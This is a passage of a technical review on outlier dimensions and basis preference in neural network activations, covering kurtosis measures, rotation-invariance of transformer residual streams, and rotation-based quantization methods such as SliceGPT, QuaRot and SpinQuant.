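This measure equals 1 if all coordinates have the same typical magnitude, and approaches d if one coordinate dominates. Over many inputs, the spike example gives 511 in the native axes and about 2 after a random rotation, because the rotation spreads the spike somewhat unevenly. Neither 1 nor 3 is the right baseline for a random basis.

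He and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the largest absolute value in a vector divided by the median absolute value. In the spike example, this ratio is about 74 in the native axes and about 5 after a rotation.

The advantage of Kurt(X) is that it is part of an exact identity. Two matrices are involved. XᵀX has an entry for each pair of coordinates, and XXᵀ has an entry for each pair of inputs, namely the dot product of their activation vectors. The squared entries of the two matrices always have the same sum, because Tr(XᵀX·XᵀX) = Tr(XXᵀ·XXᵀ). If we rescale X so that the average squared activation is 1, the diagonal entries of XᵀX are n·sⱼ², and the identity becomes

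n²d · Kurt(X) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ (XXᵀ)²,

where the right-hand side adds up the squares of all the entries of XXᵀ. Rotating the activations leaves that side unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The total on the left is therefore fixed too, and a rotation can only move some of it between the diagonal and off-diagonal parts. For the spike example, after dividing everything by n²d:

| | Native axes | After a random rotation |
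|---|---|---|
| Diagonal part, Kurt(X) | 511 | 2 |
| Off-diagonal part | 0 | 509 |
| Total | 511 | 511 |

The total measures how unevenly the activations spread over directions, regardless of the choice of axes. The diagonal part measures how much of that unevenness appears as differences in size between individual coordinates. In rotated axes, the spike is still there, but it appears as a relationship between coordinates. Each coordinate has a small share of it, and the products of different coordinates no longer average to zero.

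He and colleagues use the identity to link outliers to a known problem in deep networks, in which the activation vectors for different inputs become nearly identical. For vectors of equal length, the total rises from nd² when they are all orthogonal to n²d² when they are all the same. They suggest that this growth raises Kurt(X), but acknowledge that the off-diagonal part could increase instead. The identity holds equally in every basis, so it can't explain why large values end up on native axes. That requires something that treats the native axes differently from others.

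### Counting activations around an axis

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* uses only the directions of activation vectors. It rotates a pointer through a full circle in the plane spanned by two axes of the basis under test, starting along one of them. At each angle, it measures the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle of the pointer. It repeats this for every pair of axes. If the axes are perpendicular, activations that cluster around them produce a peak every 90 degrees. Activations that cluster midway between the axes produce peaks where an aligned layer would have troughs. Applying the method to the basis vectors themselves gives a reference curve.

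The width of the beam affects which clusters are detected. The main experiments count vectors whose cosine with the pointer is at least 0.9, or within about 26 degrees. In the 24-dimensional layer of one test network, fewer than one in a billion random directions would fall that close to a given axis, so chance is very unlikely to produce a clear peak. But a narrow beam misses looser clustering, and some networks showed a signal only with a cosine threshold of 0.8 or lower. In the spike example, which is an extreme case, each vector is about 32 degrees from the first axis, so lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the count from none of the vectors to all of them.

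The method can test any basis, so it allows for controls. One network used a version of tanh that acted along rotated axes instead of the native ones. After training, its activations gave a clear oscillating signal along the rotated axes, but not along the native axes or a random set. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), compares this kind of function with one that has no special directions.

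Planes that share an axis must all give the same count when the pointer lies along that axis, so their curves cross there. In untrained networks, this artefact can look like a faint pattern, but the average curve doesn't follow the reference.

### Large coordinates, ordered axes and special directions

Researchers may use the phrase "favour certain directions" to describe quite different patterns in activations. The table uses three artificial layers with 1,000 coordinates to show how the measures respond to each pattern. Its arrows point from the native value to the value after a random rotation.

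| Artificial layer | Kurtosis within each vector | Kurt(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise plus a spike of ±50 on the first axis | 512 → 3 | 511 → 2 |
| One active coordinate per input, with each active equally often | 1,000 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Noise plus a spike of ±50 along a random direction | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |

With a spike on the first axis, both measures detect the preference, but it concerns only one coordinate. In the layer with one active coordinate per input, the preference involves the whole basis, but Kurt(X) doesn't detect it because no coordinate is larger than the others on average. A spike along a random direction puts just as much variance along one direction as a spike on an axis, but it doesn't make the native axes special.

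De Varda and colleagues looked for order across the whole basis in 12 language models. They first standardized each unit so that a few units with large values could not dominate. Standardizing has to come before rotating, because rotation spreads those large values over every coordinate, and standardizing can't then remove them. They then fitted a linear model to predict linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the activations. In every language model, the linear model's weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than in random rotations.

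They also matched each property with the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly. For ratings of how strongly words evoke each of the senses, the average correlation was 0.054 higher in the native basis than after a random rotation. On each of five sets of properties, the native basis did better than a random rotation for at least 9 of the 12 models. But the best rotation they could find did much better than the native basis, so the native axes are favoured over random ones but are far from the best axes for these properties.

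A direction can also be special without being a coordinate axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the residual stream relative to the direction of the model's own prediction. In every model and set of prompts tested, this revealed a steeper gradient in the complexity of the activations than ordering directions by variance did. The paper distinguishes this from a preference for coordinate axes. Rotating the stream and the weights together would also rotate the prediction direction and leave the finding unchanged.

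Data can even have a complete set of special axes that differ from the native ones. Rohe and Zeng analysed the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. When they plotted the main directions of variance against each other, the points formed streaks at an angle to the axes. Varimax, which looks for the rotation with the heaviest tails, lined the streaks up with the axes. A network's activations could be arranged in the same way. If its native axes look no different from random ones, the activations don't favour the native basis, but they may still be highly structured in another basis.

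## The transformer residual stream: favoured coordinates in a model that can be rotated

In large transformers, the residual stream's native axes differ markedly from random ones because a few coordinates take values many times larger than the rest on most inputs. Yet the algebra of normalization implies that one can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes. The residual stream is the main known case of a basis that training favours but the computation does not require.

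### Six coordinates in a large model

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) came across these coordinates while trying to run language models in 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the memory a model needs. The simplest method they tested scales an array of activations so that its largest absolute value becomes 127, then rounds every entry to a whole number. This raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion parameters from 12.5 in full precision to 19.1, compared with 14.6 for a model half its size. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

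The problem came from values up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates. One such value stretches the range so far that most of the available whole numbers go unused and small values round to zero. Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in only 6 coordinates. In almost every outlier dimension, the outlier values were either all positive or all negative.

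Smaller models had outliers too, but only in some layers and on some sequences. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%. Plotted against perplexity instead of size, the rise was gradual. The pattern held in models trained with three different software frameworks, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. The remedy was to keep the outlier dimensions, never more than seven, in 16-bit arithmetic and multiply everything else in 8-bit. This brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to its full-precision score. (Deleting the same few coordinates does severe damage, which the next section takes up.)

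This would be unexpected if the stream's axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues (2023) argued that features in random directions would make the values in an activation vector roughly Gaussian. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian values is usually between 3 and 4 times the typical size, well below the 20 times observed. Something in the model or its training must therefore treat the native axes differently from other directions.

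### Testing the architecture and the arithmetic

To find out what it was, Elhage and colleagues used a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, which was small enough to retrain with modifications. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60, with more in later layers. A coordinate counted if it had one large value among 131,000 tokens, so this figure isn't comparable with the 6 coordinates in the larger model. Kurtosis, which needs no threshold, also indicated outliers in the native axes. It was far above 3 there and fell to 3 after a random rotation.

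LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers because it is the one notable operation on the stream in a standard transformer that depends on the basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single-gain RMSNorm in its place, so in principle nothing in the architecture distinguished one set of axes in the stream from another. The modified model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. LayerNorm's basis dependence therefore did not cause the outliers.

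The remaining candidate was rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated was the cause. Floating-point numbers are further apart the larger they get. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 60 are about 0.03 apart, so adding 0.01 to 60 gives 60. Near 0.5 the spacing is about 0.0005, so adding 0.01 changes the number. If a large feature and a small one share a coordinate, rounding can wipe out the small one. Training might therefore have put them on separate coordinates.

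If a trained model relied on this separation, rotating it should increase its loss, because the rotation spreads every large feature across all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues drew a random rotation R and multiplied every matrix that reads from the stream by R and every matrix that writes to it by Rᵀ. Before the rotation, the model's loss was about 3.02 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. Rotations tended to increase the loss only very slightly, by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random seeds.

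This experiment separates the two claims more clearly than any other in the study. The rotated model's residual activations are the original ones in new coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues had already found that such a rotation reduces the kurtosis to 3. The two networks predict text equally well, but only the original has outlier dimensions. Whatever function the large values serve, the model can still perform it when they are spread across all 1,280 coordinates.

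The result also rules out rounding at inference as a reason the model would need its axes. Rounding during training could still have caused the outliers. Gradients also span many orders of magnitude, and a model might develop outliers because of rounding errors that no longer matter after training.

### Training with rotations built in

To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. The "shared rotation" model used one rotation for every read and its transpose for every write, while the "independent rotations" model used a different rotation for each read and each write. Each rotation is next to a weight matrix that could absorb it, so both models can express exactly the same functions as an ordinary transformer.

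Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline. The loss curves differed slightly at first and came together within about a billion tokens. The heavy tails, however, appeared in different places:

| Model | In the stored residual stream | In what the MLP layers receive, after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Heavy tails | Heavy tails (the axes are the same) |
| Shared rotation | Kurtosis about 3 | Tails about as heavy as in the baseline |
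| Independent rotations | Kurtosis about 3 | Small tails, mainly in early layers |

The shared rotation isolates the effect of rounding when each layer's output is added to the running sum. It changes only the axes in which the computer stores that sum and does the addition. With single-gain normalization and perfect arithmetic, it would not affect training, because each layer would receive the same vector as in an ordinary model and its weights would get the same updates. If rounding in those additions caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the axes used to store the sum, but they appeared in the axes used to store the layers' weights. Rounding elsewhere could still play some part, and Elhage and colleagues describe their case against it as strong but not airtight.

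In the model with independent rotations, the layers share no axes, so a coordinate favoured by one layer's weights is a random mixture of coordinates for the next layer. Since only small tails appeared, Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer weakly favours its own axes, and that the large outliers build up when all the layers share the same axes.

This model never developed strong outliers on the axes that Elhage and colleagues checked, yet it learned to predict text as well as the baseline did. A transformer of this size therefore does not need axis-aligned outliers to run or to train well. The model may still have had large activations along some direction that was not an axis, which kurtosis would not detect.

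With LayerNorm ruled out and rounding unlikely, the strongest remaining suspect was the Adam optimizer.

### Rotating large models to make them cheaper

One could object that a 200-million-parameter model is a poor test. At that size the outliers are not yet systematic by the standard of Dettmers and colleagues, and the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated had a non-standard normalization layer. Perhaps a larger model, whose outliers occupy the same few dimensions in every layer, does depend on its axes.

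The best evidence against this comes from engineers who, since 2024, have been rotating large public models to make them smaller or faster.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use rotation to delete parts of a model. Their method rests on the identity

RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X),

where each row of X is the activation vector for one token and Q is any orthogonal matrix. They prove that one can therefore rotate the whole network exactly, once the gains and any mean subtraction have moved into the neighbouring weights.

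For Q they choose the principal components of the activations, ordered from most variance to least. The last coordinates have very little variance, so they delete those coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation is exact, so only the deletion introduces an error. After they removed 25% of the coordinates, LLaMA-2 70B kept 96% of its zero-shot accuracy, or 99% with some further training. When they instead deleted the columns with the smallest norm, without choosing better axes first, perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few columns.

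The principal directions change with depth, so SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block. The connection that carries the stream past each block then needs an extra matrix, Qᵀ from one block times Q from the next, to change the stream's axes. (Van Nierop extends the symmetry in the same way.) The extra matrix slows the model slightly, and it isn't needed if the whole network shares a single rotation.

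Rotation has become even more common in quantization, the practice of storing and multiplying numbers with few bits. The spike example from the previous section shows why. The vector has 1,000 coordinates, with a spike of 50 on one and Gaussian noise of variance 1 on all of them. A typical 4-bit scheme divides the vector by a seventh of its largest absolute value and rounds to whole numbers from −7 to 7. The levels are then about 7 apart, so any value smaller than about 3.6 in magnitude becomes zero, and the scheme erases nearly everything except the spike. After a random rotation, the largest absolute value is typically about 6 and the levels are about 0.9 apart. Most of the noise then survives rounding, and the spike survives too because the rotation has spread it across all the coordinates.

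*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole language models. It rotates with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, after randomizing some of the signs. The key matrix Wₖ of an attention layer, for example, becomes Qᵀ·diag(α)·Wₖ, where α is the list of normalization gains. The new matrix has the same shape, so multiplying by it takes no longer. With its weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on similar tasks. In 8 bits, its perplexity was 3.33, compared with 3.32 for the original 16-bit model. Such small losses after rotating the entire stream make it very unlikely that the model depends on its native axes.

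*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which credits the idea to both the 2023 study and SliceGPT, also measured the activations before and after rotation. In LLaMA-2 7B, the kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was about 3 in all of them afterwards. Elhage and colleagues had found the same pattern in a model one thirty-fifth the size.

Liu and colleagues then freeze the model's weights and optimize the rotation to minimize the quantized model's error, using 800 text samples. The full-precision model computes the same function throughout. Plain rounding to 4 bits had cut LLaMA-2 7B's average accuracy from 66.9% to 37.1%. With learned rotations and a more careful method of rounding the weights, accuracy was 64.0%.

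Both quantization methods also rotate activations inside the layers, where some operations need particular axes. The hidden layer of an MLP has its own outliers. The matrix after the hidden layer can undo a rotation, but the matrix before it can't apply one, because the activation function comes between that matrix and the rotation. The rotation therefore has to be computed separately every time the model runs. Ashkboos and colleagues measured up to 7% extra time for their 4-bit linear layers, and Liu and colleagues report about 8% for a whole model. Rotary position embeddings cause the same problem for queries and keys. Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because the rotation is merged into the stored weights.

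### Why stretching the stream is different

In a transformer with normalization, the residual stream can be rotated if the rest of the model is adjusted to compensate. Other linear transformations generally can't be compensated for in this way, because the normalization layer divides by the vector's length, which only rotations preserve. Elhage and colleagues began with a broader expectation than their experiments support. They argued that any full-rank linear transformation would work because layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, which would be true without normalization.

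For example, suppose we double the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but the first becomes (6, 4), which is 44% longer, and the second becomes (8, 3), which is 71% longer. Normalization now divides them by different amounts, so a fixed matrix in the next layer can't correct both.

The general argument is short. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes the stream and a matrix B accounts for the change after normalization, so that RMSNorm(Ax) = B·RMSNorm(x) for every nonzero x. Writing |x| for the length of x, this means

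Ax/|Ax| = Bx/|x|, and so A⁻¹Bx = (|x|/|Ax|)·x.

The matrix A⁻¹B therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A matrix can do this only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so A must stretch every vector by the same factor. A is then a rotation, apart from an overall change of scale, which normalization cancels.

A transformer therefore depends on the lengths and angles in its residual stream, but not on the axes. This matters for interpretability because the angle between two directions in the stream is not an arbitrary result of how someone chose to write the weights, as it would be in a purely linear network.

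### Telling rotated copies apart with few bits

The identities above are exact for real numbers, but computers use approximations. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos and colleagues state that rotation leaves the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision". The relabelled models that Sweeney tested differed from the originals by rounding errors even in 32-bit arithmetic, although relabelling doesn't mix coordinates. For SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues computed the principal components for the rotation in double precision because single precision affected the final accuracy.

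Rotated copies of a model that are equivalent in full precision can perform very differently once they are quantized to 4 bits. Liu and colleagues applied different random rotations to make 100 copies of LLaMA-2 7B, then quantized their weights and activations to 4 bits. The best copy scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst. Among copies made with random Hadamard matrices, the spread was still as large as 6 points.

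Hadamard matrices also do better on average than random rotations. The spike example suggests that this is because a Hadamard matrix divides the spike equally, adding or subtracting 1.6 at every coordinate, while a random rotation gives some coordinates several times that share. This makes the largest value bigger and the rounding coarser. In the *QuaRot* experiments, 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 7.45 with a random rotation and 6.10 with a Hadamard one, compared with 5.47 for the 16-bit model. In the 70B model, the two rotations differed by only 0.28. *DFRot* (2024) traces this gap to a few tokens with extremely large activations. When those tokens were kept in 16-bit and the rest in 4-bit, the two kinds of rotation performed equally well in every LLaMA model tested.

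The choice of axes can also determine whether a quantized model works. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that runs a translation model in 8-bit integers, with one scale for a whole array of activations. In the native axes, the output was unusable. An exact rotation, which made no difference to the floating-point model, improved the ratio of signal to rounding noise by about 11 decibels, or roughly two bits of precision. The chip then produced the reference translation exactly.

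This is consistent with the algebra, because rounding is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The axes of a quantized stream therefore matter for the same reason that they matter to a ReLU. With 16 or 32 bits, the rounding steps are so fine that the function is almost a straight line and the dependence on the axes is negligible, but with 4 bits it is not. Whether the residual stream needs a particular basis thus depends partly on numerical precision, and the same trained weights can need one at 4 bits but not at 16.

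But this dependence doesn't show that the outliers make the native axes the right ones, because the axes that training favours are a particularly bad choice when all the coordinates of a vector share one scale. Engineers rotate away from them for that reason. The 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues is an exception because it relies on the outliers staying on a few known coordinates, which it handles at higher precision. A rotated copy of the same model would have no small set of coordinates to set aside.

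## Needing a direction versus needing a basis

Elhage and colleagues concluded that training favours the native axes of the residual stream, and called this "a side effect more than it is necessary". Deletion experiments are consistent with that view. Removing the outlier dimensions can wreck a model, which shows that trained models depend on the large values, but not that those values have to lie along coordinate axes.

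### Deleting a few coordinates

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied BERT and its relatives, which are transformers trained to fill in masked words. Each layer of these models ends with a LayerNorm, so setting a dimension's gain and offset to zero removes that dimension from the layer's output. Removing two outlier dimensions from every layer of RoBERTa, one of BERT's relatives, changed only 48 weights but raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing two random ordinary dimensions left the loss at 2.00 on average.

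The damage was much smaller when the other weights could adjust. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a set of language tasks. Disabling its two outlier dimensions after fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a randomly initialized BERT can learn these tasks fairly well.

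Dettmers and colleagues found similar damage in much larger models. When they set the outlier dimensions (at most seven) to zero, the average weight on the most-attended token fell from about 40% to about 20%, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by 0.1%.

But setting activations to zero can be disastrous even when they carry almost no information about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines individual activations in LLaMA-2 7B that are up to 10,000 times larger than the median. A typical text has four of them, at its first token and at its first full stop or line break. Setting these four numbers to zero in one early layer made the perplexity infinite, but setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The values hardly vary from text to text, so they work like a constant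 that later layers rely on. These "massive activations" differ from the outlier dimensions described by Dettmers and colleagues, which are large at many tokens and, in this model, occupy different coordinates.

### How one large coordinate rescales the rest

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outlier dimensions control the scale of the other coordinates in the vector. A large coordinate increases the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, so the other coordinates come out smaller.

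In the earlier example of a spike of 50 among 1,000 noisy coordinates, the root mean square without the spike is about 1, so normalization barely changes the noise. The spike raises the root mean square to 1.87, which shrinks the other coordinates to 53% of their original size. A spike of 100 would shrink them to 30%. A layer can therefore shrink all the other coordinates by making one coordinate larger.

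After the division in the normalization, the spike is about 27, which would still dominate the other inputs to the next layer. But Qiu and colleagues found that the normalization gains on outlier dimensions are tiny, for example 0.006 when the average is about 1. Multiplying 27 by 0.006 gives 0.16, which is smaller than the typical value of the other coordinates, so the outlier affects the division but adds little to the next layer's input.

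They also prove a general bound. Suppose the outlier makes up a fraction r of the vector's length, the largest gain is g, and the outlier's own gain is at most εg. Then the root mean square of the output is at most

g·√(1 − r² + ε²r²),

which falls as r grows if ε is less than 1. In the example, r is 0.845, and with g = 1 the bound is 0.53.

A similar idea appeared earlier in image generation. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) traced blob-shaped flaws in generated images to a layer that normalizes each feature map separately. It hypothesized that a strong spike in one spot dominates the statistics and so sets the scale everywhere else. Removing the normalization eliminated the blobs. The large value was at a location in the image, so the trick doesn't depend on a special channel.

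### Suppressing the outliers during training

Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens.

| Version of the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 10 or 100 | – | Diverged |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
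| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping replaces any value beyond a threshold with the threshold. Training failed with a threshold of 100 or below. It succeeded at 1,000, but the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 higher. Much of the instability seems to come from attention. Gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by learned factors, largely removes the massive activations. With it, training succeeded even with clipping at 10, and the loss was 0.003 higher. That difference is small, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how much the loss varies between random seeds.

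Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with a stretched tanh that acts on each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can no longer rescale the others. Qiu and colleagues report that this raised the loss by 0.259, though the two losses in the table differ by 0.252. Their model trained successfully only at about a ninth of the baseline's learning rate, which may account for part of the increase. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh performed no worse than the baseline. Its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the baseline, and its largest activation was 153 instead of 3,818. It is therefore doubtful that transformers in general need one coordinate to rescale the others.

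If outliers serve to rescale the vector, a more direct way of rescaling it, such as gated normalization, should make them unnecessary. After each normalization layer, a small learned network computes a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, so the model can shrink the vector without first building up a large value. When Qiu and colleagues added this to the model with gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved by 0.006. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the most extreme gain was 0.73, compared with 0.004 without the gating, as there was no longer an outlier to mute.

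An experiment with the MLP layers supports the same explanation. Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which limits how large the outputs can get, raised the baseline's loss by 0.011. In the model with both kinds of gating, the sigmoid did slightly better than SiLU. The sigmoid therefore seems to have hurt the baseline by making outliers harder to produce.

The better loss probably comes from the gate's ability to scale each coordinate differently, whereas an outlier shrinks all the other coordinates by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate with a single multiplier for each token, which reduced the outlier dimensions about as much but left the loss close to the baseline's. Gating may also help for other reasons. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* attributes the benefits of gated attention to an added nonlinearity and to gates that are mostly near zero.

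In a later talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu calls outliers "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". The gated models support the weaker claim that rescaling is useful and outliers are one way to do it. Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from rescaling at all.

### Rescaling along any direction

The single multiplier per token serves the same function as the outliers. Because a single number does not depend on the choice of axes, this also suggests that the function does not require particular axes.

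The algebra confirms that the job doesn't depend on them. Write the activation vector as x = cu + z, where u is a unit vector in any direction, c is the size of the large component, and z is everything else, perpendicular to u. Let W be the next layer's weight matrix with the gains folded in. A gain near zero on an outlier coordinate makes the matching column of W nearly zero, so W almost ignores that direction. If W ignores u completely, then Wu = 0 and

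W·RMSNorm(x) = √d · (cWu + Wz) / √(c² + |z|²) = √d · Wz / √(c² + |z|²).

The large component now appears only through its size c, which shrinks the output. This holds whether or not u is a coordinate axis. If we rotate the stream by Q and replace W with WQᵀ, the large component lies along Qu, and the new matrix maps that direction to zero because WQᵀQu = Wu = 0.

A two-coordinate example shows that rotating the stream and the next layer's weights together leaves the output unchanged. The stream is (12, 5), where 12 is the outlier and 5 is the signal, and the next layer has weights 0 and 1, so it reads only the signal. For simplicity, normalization divides the stream by its length, 13, so the output is 5/13, or about 0.38. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the stream into (11.2, −6.6), which also has length 13, and the weights into 0.8 and 0.6. The output is then (0.8·11.2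 − 0.6·6.6)/13 = 5/13.

Trained models contain a mechanism that depends on particular directions but isn't tied to coordinates. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", units in the last MLP layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the model's predictions. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix converts the final activation vector into a score for each token. About a dozen of the vector space's 768 perpendicular directions barely affect these scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. This makes the vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks the rest of it, and the model becomes less confident without changing its ranking of the next tokens. The directions come from the whole matrix, with the LayerNorm gains folded in, and don't have to be coordinate axes.

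Stolfo and colleagues checked this by holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, which substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed LayerNorm entirely. Disabling three entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

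### What deletion and rotation test

Deletion removes a component and leaves the other weights as they are, so it tests whether the trained model uses a direction. Rotation with compensating weights keeps every component and changes only the axes that describe it, so it tests whether the model needs those axes. The two-coordinate example gives different results for the two operations:

| Change to the activation vector | Output of the original | Output of the rotated copy |
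|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Delete the first coordinate | 1 | −0.6 |
| Delete the large component, whatever its direction | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the large component does the same damage in the original and the rotated copy, because both use it in the same way. Deleting the first coordinate has different effects, because that coordinate contains only the outlier in the original but a mixture of outlier and signal in the copy. With 1,000 coordinates, deleting any one of them after a random rotation would barely matter, so Dettmers and colleagues' deletion experiment would probably have done little damage to a rotated copy of their model.

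LLaMA-2 7B shows both results. Zeroing four of its activations destroys its performance, yet engineers routinely rotate its residual stream without changing its full-precision output.

The compensating weights are essential to the rotation test. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found numerically that rotating the activations alone changed the function, while rotating them with compensation preserved it to within about 10⁻¹⁴. If a model fails after an uncompensated rotation, that shows only that its layers must agree on a set of axes.

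Clipping is harder to interpret because it acts on each coordinate separately. In the 2-billion-parameter model, whose stream has 2,048 coordinates, a Hadamard rotation would spread a single dominant value of 6,000 into contributions of about 133 per coordinate, and clipping at 1,000 would then have almost no effect. So a model could in principle avoid the limit by spreading its large component over many coordinates. The clipped model was slightly worse than the baseline, which suggests that training did not fully reach this solution. That is evidence about which solutions are easy to reach by training, and a network with the component spread out would still do the same rescaling.

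Another experiment that seems to show a need for outliers has the same limitation. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) split the residual stream into a scratch stream and a protected stream from which the model reads its final answer. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, an outlier reappeared in the protected stream, and Vemula takes this as evidence that outliers have a function. But the outlier was on the same coordinate in both streams, and the learned map that copies from one to the other starts as the identity, so the model may have copied the outlier. Even if the outlier is useful, the experiment didn't test whether it would be just as useful in another direction.

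### Multipliers that no matrix can absorb

The argument that any direction would work equally well depends on folding the gains into the next weight matrix, which some architectures don't allow. Li and colleagues consider models that normalize a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The gains then act directly on what enters the stream, with no matrix after them to absorb a rotation, so the stream can't be rotated unless the gains are all equal. BERT has the same problem because its residual connections carry values already multiplied by the gains. Rotating BERT would require replacing its lists of gains with full matrices. The deletion results of Kovaleva and colleagues therefore come from models that do need their native axes, but they need them because of where the gains are applied, not because deletion damages them.

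Some of the changes that reduce outliers also make the native axes necessary. Dynamic Tanh applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the stream, and gated normalization multiplies each coordinate by its own input-dependent factor. With either change, the adjacent weights can no longer absorb a general rotation. The resulting model may have much smaller outliers than an ordinary transformer but depend far more on its axes. The gate with one multiplier per token is an exception, because it multiplies the whole vector by a single number and the adjacent weights can still absorb a rotation.

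### Why an axis may still be convenient

The deletion results still leave one reason to think that the outliers' usefulness is connected to the native axes in an ordinary transformer. A large component works as a rescaler only if the next layer mostly ignores it. If the component lies on an axis, one small gain is enough to suppress it. In the 2-billion-parameter model, an MLP layer reads the stream through two matrices with 6,144 rows each. For the layer to ignore a component at some other angle, all 12,288 rows would have to be nearly perpendicular to it. The two solutions compute the same function, but training may find the small gain much more easily. Usefulness could therefore help explain why outliers line up with the axes, even though the alignment isn't necessary.

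Separate gains for each coordinate can't be the whole explanation for outliers on the native axes, because the model Elhage and colleagues trained with a single gain developed them too.

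## How optimizers, normalization and embeddings create favoured coordinates

The computation that Elhage and colleagues' single-gain model performs after training does not single out the native axes of the residual stream, yet the model's outliers appeared on those axes. The cause must therefore lie in training, and a symmetry argument narrows down which parts of training could be responsible.

### When no axis can be favoured

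Write θ for all the weights of a network, and Qθ for the weights after someone rotates the residual stream by Q and compensates in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Suppose that three conditions hold:

- The same architecture can hold the weights Qθ, and they give the same loss as θ.
- The random initialization is as likely to produce Qθ₀ as θ₀.
- If the optimizer takes θ₀ to θ*, then with the same data in the same order it takes Qθ₀ to Qθ*. An optimizer with this property is rotation-equivariant.

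Every training run then has an equally likely counterpart that ends at the rotated network. Across runs, any statistic of the activations has the same distribution in the native axes as in rotated ones, so training can't favour the native axes.

A single run might still produce huge activations along one direction. But that direction would be random, and in 1,000 dimensions a random direction almost never lies close to an axis. If outliers land on coordinate axes in run after run, at least one of the conditions must have failed. (Rounding could also break the symmetry, because the argument assumes exact arithmetic, but the 2023 rotation experiments made rounding an unlikely cause.)

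The argument doesn't determine how strong the resulting preference will be. A component that respects the symmetry can't create a preference for the native axes, but it can still amplify one that something else created.

Initialization is usually a minor concern. Gaussian starting weights satisfy rotational symmetry exactly. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes that weights drawn uniformly from an interval do not. But their kurtosis is 1.8, which rises to about 3 after a random rotation, so the native axes have lighter tails at the start of training, not heavier ones. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also respects the symmetry because its penalty depends only on the sum of the squared weights.

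### Gradient descent, Adam and Muon

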